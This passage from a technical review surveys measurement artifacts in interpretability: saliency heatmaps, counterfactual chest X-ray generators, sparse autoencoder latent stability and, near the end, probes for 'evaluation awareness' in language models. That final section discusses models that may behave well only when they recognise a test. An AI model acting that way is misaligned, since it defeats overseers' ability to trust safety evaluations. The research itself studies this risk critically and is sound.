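- *Feature attribution* produces heatmaps. The team used four gradient-based methods.
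- *Concept activation* measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept, such as a tag or a wrist bone, that a person defines with example images.
- *Training point ranking* estimates which training images had the most influence on a prediction.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for hand X-rays.

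| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and an ideal heatmap, images with the artifact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models, images without the artifact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, images with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The ideal heatmap highlights only the artifact. The methods came fairly close to this for the tag but failed for the blur. They also raised false alarms on normal models, which ignored the tag. On images with a tag, these models' heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to this error.

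Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that heatmaps would not warn someone who saw only images without the artifact. The evidence is less clear than the researchers suggest, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the two models' heatmaps differed considerably. But a user would normally have no clean model to compare it with, and would not know what the difference meant.

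Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms. Training point ranking gave useful evidence for all three artifacts, but only if the user chose a test image containing the artifact and noticed that the top-ranked training images contained it too.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned some participants about possible artifacts. The table gives median ratings.

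| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the spurious model, but not enough to reject it. Only people given both a warning and concept activation rejected it. Training images lowered the normal model's rating too, so they did not help people tell the two models apart.

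### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain the evidence even if people miss it. They also criticize the similarity measures. In one of their simulations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table for hand X-rays, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

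They instead trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether the explained model relies on an artifact. The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each.

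On two datasets of computer-drawn shapes, heatmaps scored 0.80 and 1.00 for a small square, 0.83 and 1.00 for a stripe, and 0.72 and 0.99 for noise over the whole image. Training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and concepts between 0.57 and 0.74. On one dataset, the classifier recognized reliance on noise with 98 percent accuracy even from heatmaps that would look normal to a person and came from noise-free images of unrelated classes.

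The two studies are compatible. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 70 models built to rely on the same artifact, and an auditor who could build such models would already know what to look for. As with a probe, the classifier's high accuracy shows that the information is present but doesn't show that anyone could use it to discover an unexpected shortcut.

### Can heatmaps flag errors at a new hospital?

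Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps help in practice. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both networks on new NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an image showed a particular finding.

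The researchers scored each heatmap by its *enrichment*, the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 80 percent of the attribution falls in a chest that fills half the image, enrichment is 1.6. A low value might mean that the network was using something outside the body.

For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and incorrect positive predictions. The table shows how well enrichment and the network's confidence separated the correct positive predictions from the incorrect ones.

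| Site | AUC, enrichment | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011 for either network. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered the AUC by 0.023. At NIH, predictions with more enriched heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely errors. In Hanoi the relationship was the opposite. Much of the reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital.

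The way the heatmap method, Grad-CAM, works partly explains the poor result. The convolutional network calculates its score by averaging evidence over a 10 by 10 grid, and Grad-CAM displays the positive evidence in each cell. Because the heatmap shows evidence already used in the score, it can't independently check that score. A confident false positive also shows strong evidence on the heatmap, usually in the chest.

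This tested for errors of any kind, not specifically for apparatus features. Enrichment could reveal reliance on a token outside the chest but would miss reliance on noise or contrast inside the lungs.

### Changing one thing in the image

Pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari was stronger evidence than any heatmap, because it changed the classifier's answer. An edited image tests reliance directly. If the patient's condition *w* stays the same and the apparatus changes from *a* to *a*′, the effect on the model's output is

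*f*(*g*(*w*, *a*′)) − *f*(*g*(*w*, *a*)).

Testing a model on edited images doesn't require anyone to interpret a heatmap, and it works for cues spread across the image as well as small ones. But someone has to choose what to edit, so heatmaps are still useful for suggesting candidates.

DeGrave and colleagues could swap laterality markers between X-rays by hand, but changing the direction of the X-ray beam or enlarging a heart requires an image generator. Researchers call the generated image a *counterfactual image* because it shows what the X-ray would have looked like if one fact had been different.

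*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray. The tool partly covers the X-ray with random noise, then removes the noise while steering the image towards a text description of the disease. Two radiologists examined 800 edited images and found 93 percent realistic. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules because they were visible in only 76 and 70 percent of the images meant to show them. For the six findings it kept, the range was 89 to 99 percent.

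They then added one finding at a time to X-rays without disease and measured how four existing models' predictions changed. They converted each prediction to a percentile among the model's predictions for the whole dataset. Ideally, only the prediction for the added finding would rise, but all four models also changed their predictions for other findings. Ark+ was the least affected overall, yet adding a lung mass raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The shortcut here is another disease, but the same method applies when the shortcut is the apparatus.

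Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on both real and edited images. Its AUC was higher than that of a model trained only on real NIH images, by 3 to 19 percent in internal tests and by 1 to 11 percent for five of the six findings in external tests.

### When the generator has learned the shortcut

RoentMod's generator was trained on X-rays of patients who often had several conditions at once. When Cooke and colleagues used it to add edema, or fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92 percent of images. When they added the other findings, an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 percent. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the model may be correctly detecting one that the generator added. A rise in the hernia score after adding edema is harder to explain this way.

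Editing may also leave traces in the image. Two of the models tended to report edema whichever disease RoentMod had added. The models may have used other diseases as a shortcut for edema, or they may have responded to edema that the edit added without being asked or to a texture left by the generator. Passing each X-ray through the editor without requesting a change would help separate these explanations. Cooke and colleagues compared the edited images with untouched originals, so any trace of editing counted as part of the effect.

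The same problem can make a model appear to rely on the apparatus. Suppose a classifier detects fluid around the lungs and ignores the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals often use one direction for patients too sick to stand, so an image generator may learn to associate that direction with fluid. When asked to change only the direction in X-rays of 100 healthy patients, the generator might also add fluid to 30 of them. If the classifier's score rises by 1 on each of those 30, the average score rises by 0.3, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the direction.

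Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested four generators on this edit. In images edited by their own generator, RadCF, a separate classifier recognized the requested direction 99.6 percent of the time, but its answer about fluid matched the original label only 72.6 percent of the time. No generator exceeded 76.2 percent on the fluid label. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes, but researchers still need to check what else an edit has changed.

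Other generators make similar errors. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows examples in which adding edema also changed a patient's apparent race or age. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an existing method for making faces look older gave some women dark patches on their chins, because older men in the training data more often had beards. Reddy (2022) notes in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that such images become harder to generate as attributes become more strongly linked in the training data. A generator trained on the same data as the classifier is therefore likely to be least reliable when the shortcut is strongest.

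Researchers can limit the damage by allowing changes only in a chosen region, as the local editing model does. This works for a marker or a patch of disease, but not for the direction of the beam, which affects the whole image. Contrast and sharpness also affect the whole image, but ordinary image-processing software can change them with a fixed formula, so they don't require a generator that has learned which patients tend to be sick.

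## Sparse autoencoders and whether their features recur

To test a cue by editing an image, a researcher must first know which cue to edit, and heatmaps mainly suggest cues that occupy a small area. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is another way to find candidate cues. It is a separate network that represents an embedding with thousands of units, called *latents*, only a few of which are active at once. If one latent responds to the scanner and another to tumors, a researcher can find the scanner latent and switch it off.

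### How a sparse autoencoder works

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a standard design. The SAE receives an embedding *z* from a frozen model and calculates the latents

*h* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(*z* − *b*<sub>d</sub>) + *b*<sub>e</sub>),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the embedding from the latents as *ẑ* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>d</sub>. The first step is the SAE's encoder and the second its decoder. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimize

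‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the values of all the latents and multiplies the sum by *λ*, so each active latent increases the loss. A *TopK* SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call the average number of active latents *L0*. Training needs no labels for the scanner or the disease.

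Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, which it adds to the rebuilt embedding when it is active. Suppose tumor tissue adds (1, 0) to a two-number embedding and scanner B adds (0.6, 0.8). A tumor scanned on B then has the embedding (1.6, 0.8). Scanner B changes both numbers, so deleting either one would leave part of the scanner's contribution in the other. An SAE whose decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would represent this image as one unit of tumor and one unit of scanner B. Researchers hope training will find these directions because they describe most images with few active latents.

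Researchers can then look for latents that track the apparatus in four steps:

1. Score each latent for its association with the apparatus and with the content, for example by the weight it gets in a linear classifier for each.
2. Look at the inputs that activate the highest-scoring latents most strongly.
3. Set the suspicious latents to zero and train or rerun the classifier on what remains.
4. Measure performance on an unseen site, and compare it with the effect of switching off equally many random latents.

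The scoring step needs records of how each image was made. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a suitable collection of 1,844 CT and MRI scans from 10 institutions, with 138 recorded facts about each image, including imaging parameters. It holds out three institutions for testing and uses an encoder with random weights as a baseline.

### Removing gender from a text classifier

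In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used latents to remove an unintended cue, gender, from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from their biography. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

The team identified latents in the language model that affected the classifier's output, then read the passages that activated them. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They judged that it probably contributed to the classifier's use of gender, so they switched it off. They kept another that responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN", because it concerned the profession itself. They measured success on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

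*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment on three language models with a faster method for choosing latents. Its classifiers were about as accurate as those made with the original method, and their gender leakage stayed near the ideal of 50 percent.

Gender is a fact about the people described, not part of the apparatus, but the procedure would be the same for a cue from the apparatus. Choosing latents by their effect on the output also helps, because it targets what the classifier relies on rather than everything the embedding encodes.

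### Switching off scanner latents in pathology

Witte and colleagues applied the idea to tissue from prostates removed because of cancer. The task was to predict from a small spot of tissue whether the patient would relapse within five years. They had 8,141 spots scanned on two machines, an Aperio and a 3DHistech, so the scanner was unrelated to the tissue.

They trained an SAE with 3,840 latents on 768-dimensional embeddings of images from both scanners, then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the latents. They ranked the latents by how strongly they indicated the 3DHistech, switched off the top ones, and trained a relapse classifier only on Aperio images. In earlier tests, switching off latents that indicated the Aperio had not helped.

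Four further sets of images tested conditions absent from training. The table gives AUCs for relapse, averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Plain embedding | All latents | 256 switched off | 3,500 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio, as in training | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 3DHistech, same tissue | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
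| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

Witte and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that switching off scanner latents makes predictions more robust. A classifier trained on plain Aperio embeddings did just as well on the other scanner, so changing scanners had caused no loss for the method to repair. Switching off 256 latents raised the AUC on the other scanner by 0.003, less than the typical variation between runs.

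The gains on the last four sets are larger, but all of those images came from the Aperio, so they test changes in tissue and preparation, not in the scanner. The best average among 13 settings tried on these four sets came from switching off 3,500 latents, which left only 340. A classifier with 340 inputs may have done better only because it is less prone to fitting noise. The team did not report relapse predictions after switching off 3,500 random latents, which would have tested this.

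They did use random latents as a control for a different measure, which is related to the Robustness Index and compares relapse with scanner. Switching off scanner latents steadily raised this measure, while switching off random ones changed it little until about 1,000 were off. The ranking therefore found latents that carry much of the scanner signal.

But many of those latents responded to the same tissue on both scanners, and some also responded to the background. A latent can distinguish two scanners by responding more strongly to a tissue structure on one of them. Switching off such a latent also removes information about the tissue.

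### Having a language model inspect the latents

Looking through thousands of latents by hand is slow, so Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, do it. They studied the link between collapsed lungs and chest drains. In their 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did.

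One study trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on embeddings of X-ray patches from a frozen encoder, RAD-DINO. It kept the 120 latents that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung. A language model then scored each latent from 0 to 10 after seeing the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted.

The team compared two sets of instructions. The *tube agent* was told about the drains and judged whether a latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The *spurious agent* was not told about drains. It judged whether a latent marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung, with medical devices, image borders and printed text given as examples. With a cutoff of 8, the tube agent selected 24 latents and the spurious agent selected 38, with 18 latents in both sets. The spurious agent also flagged heart-monitor leads, text printed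 on the image and black strips at the edge. The last two come from the apparatus, but the agent's instructions had named both as examples of what to look for.

Fel and colleagues used the latents to find directions in the embedding instead of switching them off. They scored a balanced set of 600 X-rays by how strongly each activated the selected latents. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones and derived up to eight directions from the differences. They also calculated the true drain direction from labels. Projecting it onto the space spanned by the directions from either agent's latents preserved about 98 percent of its length. Eight random directions in the 768-dimensional embedding would typically preserve about 10 percent.

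They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty for relying on an unwanted direction *v*. If the classifier's weights are *w*, one version of the penalty is (*w*·*v*)². In the earlier example, where the disease score was *u* + *v*, this would push the weight on the hospital towards zero and leave the embedding unchanged.

The researchers measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups of images with or without a collapsed lung and with or without a drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3 percent, and training on balanced data reached 56.0 percent. Several versions of the penalty reached at least 56.0 percent using the agents' directions. Linear erasure with the labelled drain direction came close to that figure too, so the agents' contribution was a way to find the shortcut.

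The result is promising, but each test group had only 25 patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, so small advantages over balanced training are weak evidence of a real improvement. An accuracy of 56 percent is barely better than guessing. Although the agents saw no drain labels, the researchers had used such labels to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the best settings. They did not test the classifier at another hospital.

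A drain is easy to identify because it appears in only some patches. A scanner's contrast affects every patch, so the highlighted patches could mislead a language model just as a heatmap can mislead a person.

### Different seeds, different latents

All these methods assume that a latent corresponds to something in the model under study. But an SAE is itself an instrument, with settings such as its size and sparsity rule, and some of its latents may be artifacts of how it was trained.

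Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether features recur by training pairs of SAEs on the same language model. The SAEs in each pair received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

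On the small language model Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30 percent. Training more SAEs on Pythia slowly increased the share of latents that had a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Inspecting the latents would not have revealed which ones were one-offs. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but some of the unshared ones had very good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation accurately predicted when it would be active. An auditor could find an equally clear "scanner" latent that would not reappear in a retrained SAE.

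These percentages depend on how the SAE is built and trained. SAEs with the penalty *λ*‖*h*‖₁ agreed more than TopK ones, and larger SAEs agreed less. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights. The share of strictly matched latents across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent of those still in use. But in one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained in use. Thirty-five percent of 1,699 is about 600, and 2 percent of 16,384 is about 330, so much of the improvement came from discarding latents.

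### Unstable latents in a stable space

A latent may fail to recur because it is an artifact of the SAE, or because a new SAE represents the same information with different latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation.

Researchers trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of the latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8 percent.

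Switching off unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also responded more often to superficial patterns such as capital letters and fragments of words.

Individual unstable latents did not recur across seeds, but the space they covered did. Their directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions found with one seed also described the unstable latents from other seeds well.

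Suppose scanners differ in contrast, sharpness and noise, and an embedding records these properties along three orthogonal directions. One SAE might have a latent for each property, while another might have a latent that points equally towards all three. That latent's cosine similarity with each of the first SAE's latents is only 0.58, so it would count as a new feature even though it lies in the same three-dimensional space.

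Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 recurred almost every time, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. It also suggests that an audit that discards all unstable latents could lose a real scanner signal. A space of several directions, like the one Fel and colleagues used, is a safer target than a single latent.

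As a control, the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the SAEs' latents were stable, yet automatically generated explanations of them could still score well. Checking whether latents recur therefore detects a problem that explanation scores can miss.

### More data helps recurrence, slowly

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examined whether more data makes latents more reproducible. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. The table gives the share of latents that matched the reference for the language model Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch of inputs instead of per input.

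| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most latents did not yet match. An SAE can therefore rebuild embeddings well before it settles on a particular set of latents. More data did not consistently improve results on a benchmark for removing unintended cues by switching off latents.

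The matching figures may be too high, because the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, and SAEs trained from different seeds might agree less. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence with thousands of latents.

The study also gives conditions under which more data would eventually produce the same latents. One condition is that the best possible solution contains a unique set of features. If several sets reconstruct the embeddings equally well, no amount of data will determine which one is learned.

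### Why correlated features end up in one latent

The best solution can be wrong even when it is unique. Suppose disease adds (1, 0) to an embedding and scanner B adds (0, 1). Of 100 images, 20 show disease and 20 come from scanner B. The table shows how often disease and scanner B occur together if they are correlated and if they are unrelated.

An SAE has two latents but can activate only one per image. It could have *separate* latents for disease and scanner B, or a *merged* latent that points towards (1, 1) plus one for disease alone. The last two columns give the squared reconstruction error for each image.

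| Image | Embedding | Number if correlated | Number if unrelated | Error, separate | Error, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, scanner B | (1, 1) | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Disease, scanner A | (1, 0) | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, scanner B | (0, 1) | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Healthy, scanner A | (0, 0) | 76 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

In the correlated data, the separate latents have a total error of 16 and the merged version has a total error of 2, so training favours the merged latent. In the unrelated data, the separate latents do better, with a total error of 4 against 8 for the merged version. Training can also produce a direction between these extremes. The best direction for the scanner latent is tilted about 41 degrees towards disease in the correlated data and 13 degrees in the unrelated data.

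If the SAE may activate two latents per image, the separate version has no error. The merged version still has error on healthy images from scanner B, because it would have to subtract disease to reconstruct them, and latents cannot be negative.

The merged latent is active for every image from scanner B, healthy or diseased, so to an auditor it looks like a scanner latent. But switching it off would remove the only sign of disease from 16 of the 20 sick patients, while keeping it would make the healthy patients on scanner B look partly sick.

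*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. One trained with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features, but its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features under the same limit. Features that rarely occurred together were also mixed, with a negative sign. An L0 of 18 caused mixing too, because an SAE that can use more latents than it needs can reconstruct an embedding from many wrong combinations.

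The number of latents also matters. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied an SAE too small to give two features a latent each. The second feature was present 20 percent of the time when the first was present and 10 percent otherwise. With a weak sparsity penalty, the latent for the first feature absorbed part of the second. A stronger penalty or a larger SAE prevented this. Making an SAE sparser can therefore reduce mixing in some situations, though it can cause mixing in others.

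Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They train SAEs with several values of L0 and measure the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. Mixing features makes the directions more alike, so a high value suggests mixing. In two language models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and simple probes on the latents also worked best around that point. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The check is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one, and an encoder for X-rays or tissue may need a very different L0.

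No sparsity setting can separate features that always occur together. If every sick patient in the training data came from scanner B and every healthy one from scanner A, a single latent could represent both disease and scanner, and any penalty on activity would favour it over two separate ones. The SAE's training data must therefore include exceptions, such as healthy patients scanned on B, even if the classifier's data does not. Witte and colleagues avoided this problem by training their SAE on images of every tissue sample from both scanners.

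### What recurrence can establish

A latent that merges several features can recur in every run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true features even if it starts with them. Different seeds would then tend to produce similar mixtures, because the mixtures come from correlations in the data rather than the random starting weights. A latent that tracks only the scanner is also likely to recur, since a scanner changes thousands of embeddings in the same way.

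In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between seeds is reliability, because two SAEs that differ only in their seeds are almost the same method. Testing validity means changing the apparatus while keeping the subject the same. Witte and colleagues' paired scans could be used for this, for example to calculate each latent's ICC across the two machines. Recurrence across seeds shows that a latent is not an accident of one training run, but a latent that tracks only the scanner can recur as easily as one that tracks the disease.

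## Prompt format and sensor readings in language models

When researchers probe a language model for a concept, they need two sets of prompts, such as true statements and false ones. The template, length and source of those prompts correspond to the scanner in medical imaging. If one set is longer or comes from a different website, a probe can separate the two even if the model does not represent the concept. Prompts are easy to change, so researchers can put the same content into several templates, much as they might scan one patient on several machines.

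### Telling a test from ordinary use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (*deployment*). If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, safety tests would be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test.

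Models do not always say so, and researchers therefore also train probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates, such as multiple choice, and users' messages do not. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two factors by crossing format with context in four sets of prompts:

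- questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three exam-style benchmarks
- the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing conversational reasoning
- the first messages of real conversations with ChatGPT, from a collection called ShareGPT
- ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as benchmark questions.

The probes used Llama 3.1 8B's embedding of the last token in each prompt. The *standard* probe learned only from the first and third sets, as in earlier work. The *paired* probe learned from all four, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

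| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Free-form | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Free-form | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was right 99 percent of the time on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on. Its accuracy over all four sets averaged 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The paired probe averaged 98 percent. Results were similar at other layers.

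Neither length nor tone explains the standard probe's errors. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova selected ShareGPT messages that matched the benchmark lengths before training. When DeepSeek-V3 made the messages sound academic but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. Some rewritten questions accidentally included an answer, and removing those answers raised the error rate from 55–70 percent to about 94 percent.

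The standard probe clearly tracks prompt format, but the model may still have evaluation awareness. A question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test, and a person would probably also guess that it was one. The "deployment" label on a rewritten message describes the message's history, which the model cannot see.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, and Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, say that paired training recovers a genuine signal of context. The evidence for this is weak. The design separates context from format but not from source, because both deployment sets come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation set does. The test prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts, so the probe could have succeeded by recognizing ShareGPT's topics or DeepSeek-V3's style. The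 perfect score on MuTual is easier to explain by source, since the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign of a test.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. These were the only evaluation prompts from sources the paired probe had not seen.

### Rewrites and matched prompts

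Nayan and colleagues compared models' answers with probe readings. They asked 37 open models whether conversations came from an evaluation. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four sets, the best AUC was only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B's AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The models' answers, like the standard probe's output, mostly tracked prompt format.

Nayan and colleagues had a language model reword 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances. One model's accuracy at recognizing evaluations fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. Probes trained on the original wording still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out prompts. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer but not its internal representation of being in a test.

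*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, based on the same 400 prompts in their original wording. Word counts alone separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. The evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, with words like "choices" and "would", while the deployment prompts are real requests, with words like "write" and "me". A reworded multiple-choice question is usually still a multiple-choice question, so a probe that had learned this difference could also survive the rewording.

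To avoid training on benchmarks, Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair shared a task and differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences between the paired embeddings to get a direction, then used it to score 100 real user messages and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. In all six models they tested, the AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, though it was below 0.5 at several other layers.

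The benchmark prompts and user messages still differed in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences because they derived it from matched pairs. However, matching controls only the data used to derive the direction. A direction that distinguishes evaluators from users may also respond to formal writing, and the benchmark prompts may be more formal than the user messages. The team also compared the direction with random directions, which can rule out chance but not a difference in formality.

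Noël tested how much the wording of matched prompts matters. He wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and put the same task text in each, which gave 36 directions per model. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different framings had an average similarity of 0.37.

The framing also changed whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported that it rises, while Manek (2026) had found the opposite. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, Noël's correlation between score and size ranged from −0.988 to 0.939 and was positive for 21 of the 36 directions and negative for 15. A researcher could therefore have obtained either result by choosing the framing.

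To measure the problem, Noël used a relative of the intraclass correlation in which the language models take the place of the subjects and the framings take the place of the scanners. For *k* framings and *n* blocks of test items, it is

*Eρ*² = *σ*²<sub>model</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>model</sub> + *σ*²<sub>model-by-framing</sub>/*k* + *σ*²<sub>model-by-item</sub>/*n* + *σ*²<sub>error</sub>/*kn*).

With one framing, as in most studies, the generalizability coefficient (*Eρ*²) was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that the model-by-framing variance is more than 40 times the variance between models. Adding framings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models, and Noël deliberately varied the framings. Across three model families, the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, and even the highest value is far below the usual standard of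 0.80.

In these studies, a signal in the embeddings separates benchmark prompts from users' messages but is only weakly related to the models' outputs. Nayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between models' probe scores and their success at recognizing evaluations. Heidari and colleagues compared individual prompts within each model and found no correlation larger than 0.19 in absolute value.

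Researchers disagree about what the signal means. Nayan et al. and Heidari et al. treat it as a representation of being in a test, partly because adding such a direction to a model's embeddings changes its output. In one experiment by Nayan et al., this made Llama 3.1 8B label every deployment prompt an evaluation, while random directions had no such effect. This is evidence that the model can use the direction, but a direction that only meant "this looks like an exam" could have the same effect.

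### Probes for truth

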